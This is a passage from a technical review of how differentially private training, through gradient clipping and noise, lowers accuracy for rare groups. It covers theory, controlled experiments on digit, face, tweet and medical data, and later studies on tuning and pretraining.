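In the example batch, clipping shortens the average gradient from 0.70 to 0.49 and turns it by 43 degrees. A learning rate 1.43 times as high would correct the length. The turn changes how much the step helps each group relative to the other, and no learning rate can correct that, because it multiplies both coordinates by the same number. Giving the minority back its original push would take a learning rate 25 times as high, which would move the majority's parameter 25 times too far at every step and probably make training unstable.

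Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors separately on MNIST, with the digit 8 reduced to about 1% of the training data. They did two runs without noise, one where each step had the correct direction but the clipped gradient's length, and one where it had the correct length but the clipped gradient's direction.

| Error in each step | Accuracy on 2s (%) | Accuracy on 8s (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0 | 93.5 |
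| Direction only | 96.8 | 84.1 |

Direction errors did more damage than length errors to both digits, and the difference was over four times as large for the rare one. This is good evidence that direction errors are worse, but weaker evidence that they explain most of the harm from DP-SGD, because no run in the comparison was free of both errors. In the same paper's main experiment, ordinary training got 84.3% of the 8s right and DP-SGD only 26.3%. The two experiments must have used different settings, since it is otherwise very unlikely that a model trained with shortened steps would beat the ordinary one by nine points. Still, direction errors alone left accuracy on the 8s far above 26.3%.

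The split between length and direction errors is also partly a matter of convention. One can shorten the correct gradient and then turn it, or turn it and then shorten it. Both orders give the same final step, but they assign different shares of the damage to each error, because turning a long step does more damage than turning a short one. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that no definition separates the two errors completely. One also cannot add up the damage from single steps to get the excess loss of the finished model, since each step starts from parameters that earlier errors have already affected.

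Their analysis improves on the condition Tran and colleagues proved, which considers only the lengths of gradients. If clipping leaves the direction of the step nearly unchanged, direction errors cause almost no gap between groups, however long one group's gradients are. Long gradients make the damage worse when clipping turns the step away from a group. On the Adult income data, the earlier condition did not detect at any step that clipping was harming one group more, while a bound based on angles came close to the true difference. The newer bound also assumes a convex loss, although it held in this test on a neural network.

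### Why group size is not enough

A small group is at a disadvantage in several ways. Xu and colleagues derived a limit on the error in a group's average gradient, for the simplified case in which each gradient is a single number and the noise has a Laplace distribution (a more sharply peaked relative of the bell curve). If the batch contains bₖ members of group k, then

expected error ≤ C/(bₖε) + average amount by which the group's gradients exceed C

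where ε is the privacy budget for one batch. The true error is at least half of this. The part due to noise is inversely proportional to the number of group members, so in the example it is 49 times as large for the minority as for the majority. The part due to clipping is 24 for the minority and zero for the majority.

The same formula shows how tuning for overall accuracy can harm a small group. Suppose ε is 0.1 for the batch. The clipping bound that minimizes total error is then the tenth-largest gradient length. Only two gradients in the example are longer than 0.5, so this bound is 0.5, and clipping to it shortens the minority's gradients by a factor of 50.

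Small groups also tend to keep long gradients during training. They contribute little to each step, so the model improves slowly on them, and their examples' loss stays high while other groups' gradients shrink. Clipping then removes more of the small groups' contribution, which slows the model's improvement on them further. Xu and colleagues explain the harm to the rare 8s this way.

But groups of equal size can also have gradients of very different lengths. Xu and colleagues found that men's gradients were much longer than women's in both the balanced Dutch census and Adult, the two datasets in which private training reduced accuracy more for men. They attribute this to how complex each group's data is for the model. When Esipova and colleagues drew a sample of about 14,000 men and 14,000 women from Adult, men still lost more accuracy, 10.6 points compared with 3.6 for women.

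Conversely, clipping does not harm a rare group that the model already fits well. If each of the two minority gradients in the example were (0, 0.5), a clipping bound of 1 would leave them unchanged. Their signal-to-noise ratio would be even lower, at 1.25, but the model would also have much less left to learn about the group.

### Theorems for networks that learn features

The analyses so far treat a model as a point on a loss surface and examine how one training step moves it. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine what a small neural network learns over a whole training run. Both study networks that have one layer of trainable filters and average the filters' outputs with fixed weights. The filters use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. This makes the loss neither convex nor smooth, so the earlier proofs do not apply.

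In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Ruichen Xu and Kexin Chen assume that every input consists of two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random background. Each of two classes has a common feature and a rare one, so there are four groups. Three quantities describe a group:

- γ, its share of the data
- F = ‖u‖/σₙ, the feature-to-noise ratio, where ‖u‖ is the size of the group's feature and σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise
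- Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σₚ√d), the clipping factor, where σₚ is the strength of the background and d the number of values in a patch

They proved that, with high probability, a group's test loss is at most the sum of a part that vanishes with training, a part that shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part due to privacy that is proportional to

m/(γΛF)

where m is the number of filters per class. Longer training does not remove this last part. At a fixed privacy budget it grows with the square root of the number of steps, because more steps require more noise.

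The role of feature size is less simple than it looks. A large feature stands out from the noise, which raises F, but it also produces longer gradients, which clipping shortens more, so Λ falls. Substituting the definitions gives

1/(ΛF) = (σₙ/C) × (1 + σₚ√d/‖u‖)

A larger feature therefore still lowers the limit on the loss, but with diminishing returns. In one of Xu and Chen's experiments on artificial data, the best-placed group had a feature of size 4 and 44% of the data, while the worst-placed group had a feature of size 0.5 and 11% of the data. With the background they used, the privacy part of the limit is about 13 times as large for the worst-placed group. Its smaller share of the data accounts for a factor of 4, and its weaker feature for a factor of 3.3. In the experiment, groups with weaker features had higher losses, and the gaps widened as the noise increased. But those groups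 were mostly smaller too, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

This result seems to contradict Tran and colleagues' finding that larger inputs lead to more harm, but the two analyses measure different things. Tran and colleagues measure the length of the whole input, while Xu and Chen's ‖u‖ counts only the part that identifies the class. Both analyses imply that large irrelevant content is harmful. They differ on inputs that are large because their useful signal is strong, and neither work tests that case directly.

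An upper limit on loss cannot prove that one group does worse than another, because the true loss may be far below it. Xu and Chen therefore also proved a lower limit on expected loss, which depends on a group's share and its feature-to-noise ratio but not on the clipping factor. Both limits support their claim that small shares and weak features cause harm, but only the upper limit supports their claim about clipping.

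Their simulations suggest that the damage may appear suddenly. The loss rises gradually as noise increases, but accuracy stays high until the noise passes a threshold and then falls sharply. Two groups could therefore have the same accuracy at one privacy budget and very different accuracies at a slightly stricter one.

Experiments on real images are less conclusive. At ε = 3, accuracy on the digit 5 fell from 97% to 71% when Xu and Chen cut its training examples from 3,000 to 100. When they shrank digits by adding a border that filled 75% of the picture, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Neither test includes a non-private model for comparison, and scarce examples and small objects also reduce accuracy in ordinary training. A vision transformer, a more modern kind of network, lost only 2 percentage points from the same border.

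### Rare patterns within a class

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, assume that the background varies differently from class to class, whereas Xu and Chen treat it as useless. In pictures of digits, for example, the main signal for the class of 7s could be the usual shape of a 7, and the class-specific variation could be the odd ways people write it. A network can classify a typical 7 by the main signal, but it needs to have learned the variation to classify an atypical 7 whose main signal is weak.

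Zhang and colleagues' first theorem concerns how closely a filter comes to match the variation in a training example. They call this match memorization, although it differs from Feldman's measure. They proved that the match is at least a sum that grows with every training step, minus an amount proportional to the privacy noise. Each step adds an amount proportional to Λ/n, where n is the number of training examples and Λ is again a clipping factor, so clipping slows the sum's growth.

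The main signal has an advantage because every example in the class contains it, so the whole class pushes the filters the same way. The exact variation in one picture appears only in that picture. The theorem on test error reflects this difference by multiplying the strength of the main signal by 100 when a class has 100 training examples, but the strength of the variation by only 10, the square root of 100.

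Noise also affects the two routes differently. The noise that interferes with the main signal does not grow with the number of values in a patch, while the noise that interferes with the variation grows with the square root of that number, a factor of about 32 for patches of 1,000 values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that private training harms atypical examples more than typical ones. They also conclude that, although more pronounced variation makes an example easier to classify without privacy, it no longer improves their bound on the error once the noise is strong enough.

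These conclusions come from comparing two upper bounds, so they are plausible but unproved. The formal definition of atypical examples also favours the non-private model, because it selects examples whose variation closely matches the filters of a network trained without privacy.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues further support the argument. On artificial data at ε = 8, ordinary training learned the main signal and the class-specific variation about equally well. Private training still learned the signal, but its match with the variation was far lower and even became negative. Zhang and colleagues also ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. The non-private models were almost equally accurate on typical and atypical images, while the private models were markedly less accurate on the atypical ones. This comparison includes a non-private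 baseline, and the ranking did not depend on any trained model. However, it does not establish that the atypical images required memorization, because those images could simply be harder to classify.

### What the theorems assume

Both proofs assume that every batch contains at least a fixed fraction of the dataset. Typical experiments use batches of a few hundred examples from datasets of tens of thousands. The main features must be perpendicular to one another, so that learning one doesn't affect learning another. Both proofs also assume that the model's loss on any test example never falls below some fixed positive value. Xu and Chen require features to be large compared with both the background and the privacy noise, and Zhang and colleagues require networks and inputs that are large relative to the number of examples.

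The limits contain unspecified constants, so they can't be used to calculate a group's loss in a real network. The main theorems also start from random parameters, whereas a large pretrained model already contains features that rare groups may share with common ones, and its many layers change together. Xu and Chen leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future work. The theory is unsettled even for two-layer networks, since both works cite a proof by Shi and colleagues that private training can generalize better than ordinary training under some conditions.

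### Clipping or noise

Esipova and colleagues attribute most of the harm to clipping. They argue that noise has no preferred direction, so its errors tend to cancel over many steps, while clipping biases every step against the same groups. If the gradients in the example stayed the same for 100 steps, the minority's signal would grow 100 times but the noise only 10 times, raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.5 to 25. They also found that algorithms that preserve the gradient's direction reduced the gap between groups despite larger noise terms. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) also treats clipping as the cause, and notes that the privacy guarantee for a whole group weakens too fast with the group's size to explain the harm found in experiments.

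The cancellation argument is only partly right, because noise raises the expected loss wherever a group's loss curves upward, even though it does not shift the parameters in any direction on average. Tran and colleagues' noise term is positive in those places. Noise has a larger role in the two-layer theorems. In Xu and Chen's limit, the privacy part disappears if σₙ is zero, even when clipping is severe. Clipping can still do harm, because it slows learning and enlarges the other error terms.

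Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of clipping bound. Esipova and colleagues used bounds between 0.1 and 1, low enough for clipping to have a large effect. At a high bound, the noise term would dominate.

Clipping and noise also interact. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that accuracy on the rare 8s was 93% with clipping alone, 93% with noise alone and 77% with both. Similarly, in the example batch, noise of 0.8 without clipping would leave the minority with a signal-to-noise ratio of 62.5, slightly better than the majority's. Clipping without noise would leave the minority's signal weak but steady, so it could add up over a long training run. With both, the ratio is 2.5, because clipping has shrunk the signal to nearly the size of the noise. A formula that assigns each step's damage separately to clipping and to noise misses much of this effect, because noise does more harm to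 a group that clipping has kept the model from learning.

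## Controlled experiments on image and text classifiers

Researchers have tested whether private training harms rare groups by deliberately making a group scarce, then training models on the same data with and without differential privacy. Demelius and colleagues credit the first demonstration to a paper by Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Shmatikov. The paper covers images of digits, faces and wildlife, as well as tweets and a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts.

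### Faces, tweets and wildlife

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned an image network with 11 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify faces as male or female. The training data had 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces, both at ε = 5.69 and at ε = 9.16.

The size of that difference is uncertain. The 5,000 test faces had the same 59-to-1 ratio, so only about 83 were darker-skinned, which gives a standard error of about four points. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different collection of photographs, so part of the drop could reflect lighting or framing rather than skin colour.

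In a second test, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov drew 60,000 faces at random from one collection, trained models to classify age, and compared accuracy across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. Private models tended to do worse on the smaller subgroups, and the largest losses were in subgroups that the non-private model already classified badly. A conference reviewer objected that the paper gave no trend line or statistical test for these patterns. But chance alone would tend to produce the opposite of the second pattern, because a subgroup whose non-private accuracy was low by chance should lose less on average.

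The tweet experiment used 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, each set split equally between positive and negative. At first, private models with ε below 10 could not match the non-private model even after two days of training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore made the task easier by giving 90% of the tweets an emoji that indicated both sentiment and dialect. All models then classified the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly. On the African-American English tweets, accuracy dropped much more for the private models (ε = 3.87 and 8.99) than for the non-private one.

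A model could do well by learning the emojis and ignoring the words. Each emoji for African-American English appeared in about 450 tweets, and each one for Standard American English in about 27,000. The result is good evidence that private training makes a rare marker harder to learn, but weak evidence about dialect.

Poursaeed contributed the wildlife experiment, which used 60,000 iNaturalist photographs in eight broad classes, ranging from birds (20,574 photographs) to ray-finned fishes (1,119). At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the non-private one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones. However, both models classified reptiles well, even though that class had fairly few photographs.

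Memory limits forced a batch size of 32, which must have made the harm worse. An average batch contained 11 bird images and 0.6 fish images. With a noise multiplier of 0.6, the birds' signal could be at most 18 times as strong as the noise, while the fishes' signal could at most equal it. Each pass through the data took 3.5 hours, so the experiment included only one full private run.

### Clipping and noise, separately and together

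The digit experiment is more informative because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could change one thing at a time. They chose the digit 8 as the rare class because the non-private model misclassified it most often, and they cut its training images from 5,851 to 500. For comparison they used the digit 2, which the model seldom confused with an 8. They trained the same small network for 60 passes over the data in each of four runs, with only clipping (bound 1), only noise (multiplier 0.8), both, or neither. The run with both had ε = 6.23.

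| Training | Accuracy on 8s (%) | Length of the average gradient for 8s |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97 | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 passes |
| Clipping only | 93 | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 passes |
| Noise only | 93 | high at first, then a quick fall |
| Clipping and noise | 77 | as high as 170, still 110 after 60 passes |

Accuracy on the 2s stayed at 98 to 99%. The first row shows that 500 examples of the underrepresented class were enough for 97% accuracy without privacy, so a simple shortage of data doesn't explain the drop. Clipping and noise each lowered accuracy on that class by 4 points when applied alone. Together, as the privacy guarantee requires, they lowered it by 20 points, 12 more than the sum of their separate effects.

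The gradient lengths are consistent with clipping shrinking the rare group's signal until noise can obscure it. After 60 passes of private training, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110, which means the network fitted them badly.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then varied the other settings:

- Larger batches narrowed the gap between the digits. But as the batch size rose from 16 to 512, ε also rose from about 2 to 9.16, so the experiment does not reveal how much of the improvement came from weaker privacy.
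- Longer training did not close the gap. Going from 30 to 300 passes raised ε from 4.8 to 14.4, and accuracy levelled off below that of the non-private model.
- Fewer 8s lowered accuracy on them with or without privacy. With only 50, the private models failed to learn the digit at any ε below 10, even though the non-private model could still learn it to some extent.
- Less noise did not remove the gap either. At ε = 3.87, 6.23 and 9, the gap was at least 20 points even with the best clipping bound they tried, compared with under 3 points without privacy.

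### Repeating the digit experiment

The same reviewer pointed out that 8s might be harder to learn privately, however many there are. Xu and colleagues tested this by also training on balanced data. With about 5,900 examples of each digit, private training lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on the 8s and 8.5 points on the 2s. With 500 examples of 8s, it lowered accuracy by 68.1 points on the 8s and 7.1 points on the 2s, so the 8s lost so much because they were rare.

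Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found 20 points rather than 68 with the same clipping bound, noise multiplier and number of passes. Xu and colleagues also tried higher clipping bounds, all at ε = 6.55, and the results suggest a reason for the difference.

| Clipping bound | Privacy cost for 2s (points) | Privacy cost for 8s (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
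| 4 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 |

Their learning rate was 0.01, a fifth of the rate Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used. When most gradients are longer than the clipping bound, step size depends on the learning rate times the bound, so a bound of 5 at the lower rate gives steps about as long as a bound of 1 at the higher rate. At a bound of 5, the private model got 82% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s right, close to the 77% and 98% in the original experiment. Most of the 68-point loss therefore probably comes from steps too short for the model to finish learning within 60 passes.

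In this experiment, changing only the clipping bound could cut the accuracy loss on the rare digit, 8, by more than 80% without weakening privacy. But at every bound, the 8s still lost seven to ten times as many percentage points as the 2s.

Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, repeated the design five times at each setting and compared DP-SGD with PATE. PATE splits the private data among many "teacher" models, which vote on the labels of public images. It adds noise to the votes and trains a "student" model on the results. It does not clip gradients or add noise to them. With 50 teachers, PATE's accuracy on the rare 8s was at least about twice DP-SGD's at the same ε, but still lower than its accuracy on other digits.

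PATE harms rare groups in a different way, by splitting their examples among many teachers. With 250 teachers, each had only about two 8s to learn from, and accuracy on 8s fell almost to zero. As Feldman's theory implies, the harm therefore does not depend on gradient clipping, though its size varies by method.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both methods got under 5% of the 8s right, even though 8s were still half as common as other digits. This result is hard to interpret because both methods failed almost completely on 8s, and the comparison did not include a non-private network to show how much of the failure was due to privacy.

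### Milder imbalance and looser privacy

Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, trained a network to detect smiles in 30,000 CelebA photographs and varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%. Half of the people in each dataset were smiling. Even when 30% were men, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by 5.1 points at ε = 16.2 and 5.2 points at ε = 4.98. When 0.1% were men, it widened the gap by 19 and 52 points respectively. That dataset contained 30 men, so with batches of 32, only about one batch in thirty included a man.

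Farrand and colleagues conclude that slight imbalance and loose privacy are enough to cause disparate impact. Their results support the claim about loose privacy, since the disparate impact appeared at ε = 16.2, which is so high that the privacy guarantee means little on its own.

The evidence on slight imbalance is weaker. The gap between women and men barely changed as the share of men fell from 30% to 1% and grew sharply only at 0.1%. If rarity had caused the extra five points at 30%, the gap should have grown as men became thirty times rarer. Perhaps smiles are harder to learn from the men's photographs for some other reason. Training on equal numbers of men and women would have tested this, but women were the majority in all five datasets.

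Stricter privacy did not always widen the gap. Among the private models, the one with ε = 1.15 had the gap closest to the non-private model's at every share of men except 0.1%, but its overall accuracy fell from 92% to 71% on the data with 10% men. Farrand and colleagues suggest that heavy noise makes the model almost random and therefore more equal, though 71% is still well above chance for a two-way choice. The pattern agrees with the theorem by Sanyal and colleagues that very strict privacy closes the gap by harming the majority too.

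The accuracy gap between women and men stayed roughly constant during training without privacy, but kept widening with privacy. This fits the feedback loop between clipping and long gradients.

*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2024) reports results on ordinary text without added hints. It compares scores for the best- and worst-served groups, averaged over three runs, for pretrained models with and without differential privacy. The text scores are F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

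| Task | Gap without privacy (points) | Gap at ε between 9 and 11 | Gap at ε of about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in CelebA photographs | 55.6 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Topic of blog posts | 10.8 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Sentiment of British reviews | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Sentiment of American reviews | 5.5 | 4.8 | 10.9 |

The harm in the hair-colour experiment was large, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed it. Blond men, the smallest group, made up under 1% of the photographs, and overall accuracy fell by only about two points even at the strictest budget. On text, the looser budget widened the gap by at most about four points, and on both sets of reviews the change was within the variation between runs. The gap on the American reviews doubled at ε of about 1, but the overall score also fell from 89 to 67. These groups differed in the writer's age and gender, so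 their language may have had much more in common than the two dialects in the tweet experiment.

### When the smaller group loses less

Xu and colleagues also changed the numbers of men and women in the census data, where accuracy had fallen more for men than for women, to see how much group size mattered.

| Data | Men | Women | Privacy cost for men (points) | Privacy cost for women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
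| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult, balanced | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

Removing two-thirds of the women from the Dutch data reversed the result, so group size had a strong effect there. In Adult, equalizing the numbers of men and women narrowed the difference between them only from 4.6 to 3.5 points.

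Differences in income, more than sex itself, mostly explain the Adult result. About 69% of the men and 89% of the women in Adult have the lower of the two income labels. The private model was right for 68.7% of the men and 88.4% of the women, almost exactly what a model would score by predicting low income for everybody, and it seems to have learned hardly anything else. Men lost more accuracy because a larger share of them had high incomes, so the non-private model had more high earners to classify correctly.

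If so, high earners of both sexes bore the loss. High-earning women made up under 4% of the data, and the private model probably misclassified nearly all of them. Women as a group still look almost unharmed because so few of them had high incomes. A split by sex can therefore hide severe harm to a smaller subpopulation, so Adult is weaker evidence than it appears against the claim that private training harms rare cases most.

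Xu and colleagues propose gradient length as a better guide than group size to which group loses more accuracy. At the end of private training, the average gradient was longer for men in Adult (0.41 against 0.12 for women), for women in the Dutch data with fewer women (0.52 against 0.11 for men), and for the rare 8s (100 against 14 for the 2s). In all three cases, the group with longer gradients lost more accuracy.

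Part of this agreement is circular, because a model that has failed to learn a group has long gradients for it. Under ordinary training on Adult, women had slightly longer gradients than men (0.11 against 0.08), so a developer who measured gradients before introducing privacy would have picked the wrong group. Gradient length during private training can help identify a group that is losing out, but gradient length measured beforehand may not predict which group that will be.

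Another possible predictor is how clear a group's distinguishing features are. This might explain why the iNaturalist models did well on reptiles despite their rarity, although nobody tested it. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* shows examples of handwritten digits that a private model classified correctly and incorrectly, and the misclassified ones are more often badly written. Ordinary models also struggle with badly written digits, so attributing the errors to privacy would require a comparison with a non-private model.

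Influence on each training step also matters, and groups of equal size can differ in it. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, consider training in which people choose their own level of privacy. Patients with a stigmatized disease, for instance, might ask for more protection than others. The training program then either draws their records less often or clips their gradients to a lower bound. Suppose group 1 has the stricter privacy. Tian and colleagues proved that, with a small enough learning rate and some standard assumptions, a training step lowers the expected loss of both groups if

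1 + cos θ × (q₂n₂C₂)/(q₁n₁C₁) > ς

Here θ is the angle between the two groups' summed gradients, and ς is a positive number that depends on the problem. For each group, q is the sampling rate, n the number of records and C the clipping bound. The most a group can contribute to an average step is qnC, which depends on its sampling rate and clipping bound as well as its size.

If the gradients are 120 degrees apart, cos θ is −0.5, and the condition fails whenever group 2's product is at least twice group 1's. The loss for group 1 may then rise while the loss for group 2 falls. In ordinary training, this often happens to a minority early on and reverses once the model fits the majority well. Private training may use up its privacy budget before then.

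In standard DP-SGD, q and C are the same for everyone, so the only remaining factors are the group sizes and the angle θ. The angle may explain why some rare groups are not harmed. If a rare group's gradients point in roughly the same direction as the majority's, cos θ is positive, and steps that help the majority tend to help the rare group too.

### From artificial imbalance to deployed models

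The digit experiments give strong evidence that rarity causes the harm, because the runs differ in only one way. Randomly removing 8s, while keeping the network and algorithm unchanged, increased the accuracy lost on 8s under differential privacy from 7 points to 68. The face and tweet experiments give weaker evidence, because the groups they compare differ in more than size.

None of these experiments measured the harm in a deployed system. It could be smaller there, partly because most of the experiments used small networks with little tuning. The clipping-bound results indicate how much tuning can matter, and later studies dispute whether the harm survives careful tuning or appears on other measures of performance. The imbalance between groups was also often extreme. A reviewer noted that the 59-to-1 ratio of lighter- to darker-skinned faces matches neither the American population nor,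 apparently, the world's.

Other differences could make the harm in deployed systems worse. The 500 remaining 8s were a random sample of ordinary 8s, similar to one another and mostly labeled correctly. Groups that are rare in real data may be more varied, and Feldman's theory predicts a higher loss for them. They are also harder to monitor, because a developer may have only a few dozen test cases from each group, or no label that identifies it.

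## Studies of tuned, pretrained and medical models

A badly trained private model may fail on rare groups for reasons that have little to do with privacy. Later researchers tuned private models separately, started them from pretrained networks or tested them on hospital data, and several found much less harm.

### Tuning the private model

According to Demelius and colleagues, Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues compared a tuned non-private model with two private ones in a 2023 study. One private model reused the non-private model's settings, such as its learning rate, and the other had settings tuned for private training. Santana de Oliveira's team concluded that private training need not have a disparate impact if developers tune it for overall performance.

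The evidence for this was thin. Demelius and colleagues re-analysed the results and found that reusing the non-private settings had significantly widened the gap in AUC on only two of five datasets. Tuning removed the extra gap on one of these, a census table of incomes, but did not reduce it on the other, Adult.

They then ran their own test on six datasets, with ε = 5 for every private model. They tried 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes, activation function, optimizer and clipping bound on each of the three smaller tabular datasets, and 150 random combinations on the other three. For the model with reused settings, they still chose the best of three clipping bounds. The table gives the gaps between two groups in percentage points, with AUC on a scale from 0 to 100.

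| Data (groups compared) | Accuracy gap, non-private | Accuracy gap, reused settings | Accuracy gap, tuned | AUC gap, non-private | AUC gap, reused settings | AUC gap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income (sex) | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| LSAC, bar exam (sex) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| COMPAS, re-arrest (sex) | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| ACSEmployment, employment (vision difficulty) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
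| CelebA, sex of face (eyeglasses) | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| MNIST, digits (2s and rare 8s) | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The paper gives the tuned accuracy gap on LSAC as 9.2 points but also counts it as a significant improvement, so the intended figure is almost certainly 1.9.

Private training with reused settings significantly widened the accuracy gap on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and MNIST. Tuning improved overall performance on all six datasets but fully removed the extra accuracy gap only on COMPAS.

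On COMPAS, the model trained with the reused settings was only 54.6% accurate. Predicting "no re-arrest" for everybody would score about 52%, and in some runs the model seems to have done that. Because a smaller share of the women were re-arrested, such a model is right about women more often, which creates a gap by itself. Tuning raised accuracy to 64.8%, almost the non-private 65.3%, and the extra gap disappeared.

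The CelebA result is harder to blame on poor training, because the tuned private model had 94.4% accuracy, compared with 96.1% without privacy. Yet the gap between people with and without eyeglasses grew from 5.4 to 9.3 points. About 80% of the people with eyeglasses are men, and women with eyeglasses make up only about 1.4% of the photographs, so these women probably account for much of the lost accuracy. Separate error rates for men and women also suggest this, since the larger of the two differences between people with and without eyeglasses rose from 17 to 25 points.

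The MNIST result is weaker evidence against tuning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a gap of only 21 points between 2s and 8s with a similar number of 8s, at a slightly looser ε of 6.23. The search by Demelius and colleagues, which stopped at 40 passes over the data and batches of 512, therefore probably missed better settings.

Across all the settings tested, private training usually both lowered accuracy and widened the accuracy gap between groups, though some settings did neither. The gap varied little among the most accurate private models, so developers would gain little by also selecting settings for fairness. Tuning also weakens privacy because each trial uses the private data. A tuned model's true ε is therefore higher than the reported 5 unless the privacy accounting covers the tuning trials.

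### When accuracy and AUC disagree

De Oliveira and colleagues measured gaps in AUC, while most earlier studies measured gaps in accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Accuracy depends on which side of a cutoff each score falls, so the two measures can disagree.

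| Group and model | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, non-private | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Group 1, private | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 50 | 100 |
| Group 2, non-private | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1 | 75 | 100 |
| Group 2, private | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 75 | 75 |

In group 1, private training lowers all the scores without changing their order, so accuracy drops by half while AUC stays perfect. In group 2, one positive example that was already below the cutoff drops below a negative one, which lowers AUC but not accuracy.

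The results of Demelius and colleagues show both patterns. On ACSEmployment, private training did not widen the accuracy gap between people with and without vision difficulty, but it widened the AUC gap from 3.5 to 4.5 points, and tuning did not significantly reduce it. On MNIST, the tuned private model was 36 points less accurate on 8s than on 2s, yet the AUC gap was only 1.3 points. If that AUC compares each digit with all the others, the model could still distinguish 8s from other digits fairly well, but its score for 8 was often too low for it to predict 8. Raising that score might then recover much of the lost accuracy.

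A study that reports only AUC can therefore miss harm to patients if a hospital applies one cutoff to everybody, and reporting accuracy alone may exaggerate how much the model has failed to learn.

### Private models of clinical data

Medical data provided an early test outside the standard benchmarks, and the first results were poor. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained models on records of 21,877 intensive-care stays and on 112,120 chest X-rays. Training with differential privacy at ε = 3.54 lowered the AUC of a linear model from 82 to 60 for predicting death and from 69 to 60 for predicting a stay of more than three days. They attribute the larger drop for predicting death to the rarity of deaths. But both models ended at 60, so part of the difference comes from the higher starting point.

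At ε = 0.84, the X-ray model's score fell from 84 to 49, which is no better than guessing. It had already fallen to 51 at an ε of about 174,000, where the noise was slight and the privacy guarantee was meaningless. Most of the loss must therefore come from the training method rather than the strength of the guarantee.

Private training barely changed the standard fairness gaps between Black and white patients in the records or between men and women in the X-rays. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because the models performed so poorly for everyone. They looked for hidden harm with influence functions, which estimate how much a group of training patients helps or hurts the prediction for a test patient. For Black test patients, the most helpful training group was Black patients when the model was trained without privacy, but white patients when it was trained with strong privacy.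 Across all test patients, strong privacy changed the most helpful group from patients who had died to those who had survived.

This is weak evidence of a shift away from minority patients. It covers only the linear model of deaths, and the average influences do not match the ranking of groups. With strong privacy, the average influence on Black test patients was 0.12 for Black training patients and −0.40 for white ones (positive values are helpful). The standard deviations were far larger, at 1.45 and 4.10. A loss of influence is also different from a loss of accuracy, and the accuracy of these models had fallen for every group.

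### Starting from a pretrained network

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) obtained very different results on chest X-rays. They pretrained a 72-million-parameter network on 14 million public photographs, then fine-tuned it privately on two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

| X-ray collection | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
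|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 90.0 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 |

On ImageNet, a larger network pretrained on 4 billion images reached 88.5% accuracy at ε = 8, while Cyffers reports 39.2% for a fully private model.

Berrada and colleagues divided MIMIC-CXR patients into subgroups by combinations of age, sex and race. They subtracted each subgroup's AUC from the AUC of the whole population and averaged the results over 20 training runs. At ε = 8, the private model's disparities were not systematically larger than the non-private model's. The difference in disparity between the two models varied more for small subgroups but stayed centred near zero. The researchers report the same pattern at smaller ε and on CheXpert.

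They also found no extra disparity in models trained from scratch on smaller datasets from earlier studies, so pretraining may not be the whole explanation. They hypothesize that large disparities are not inherent to private training, especially when a private model is about as accurate as a good non-private one. They list much larger batches and careful tuning of the noise multiplier among the main reasons for their models' accuracy, and these matter with or without pretraining. They warn that a subgroup may need some minimum size before it gets the same treatment as under ordinary training.

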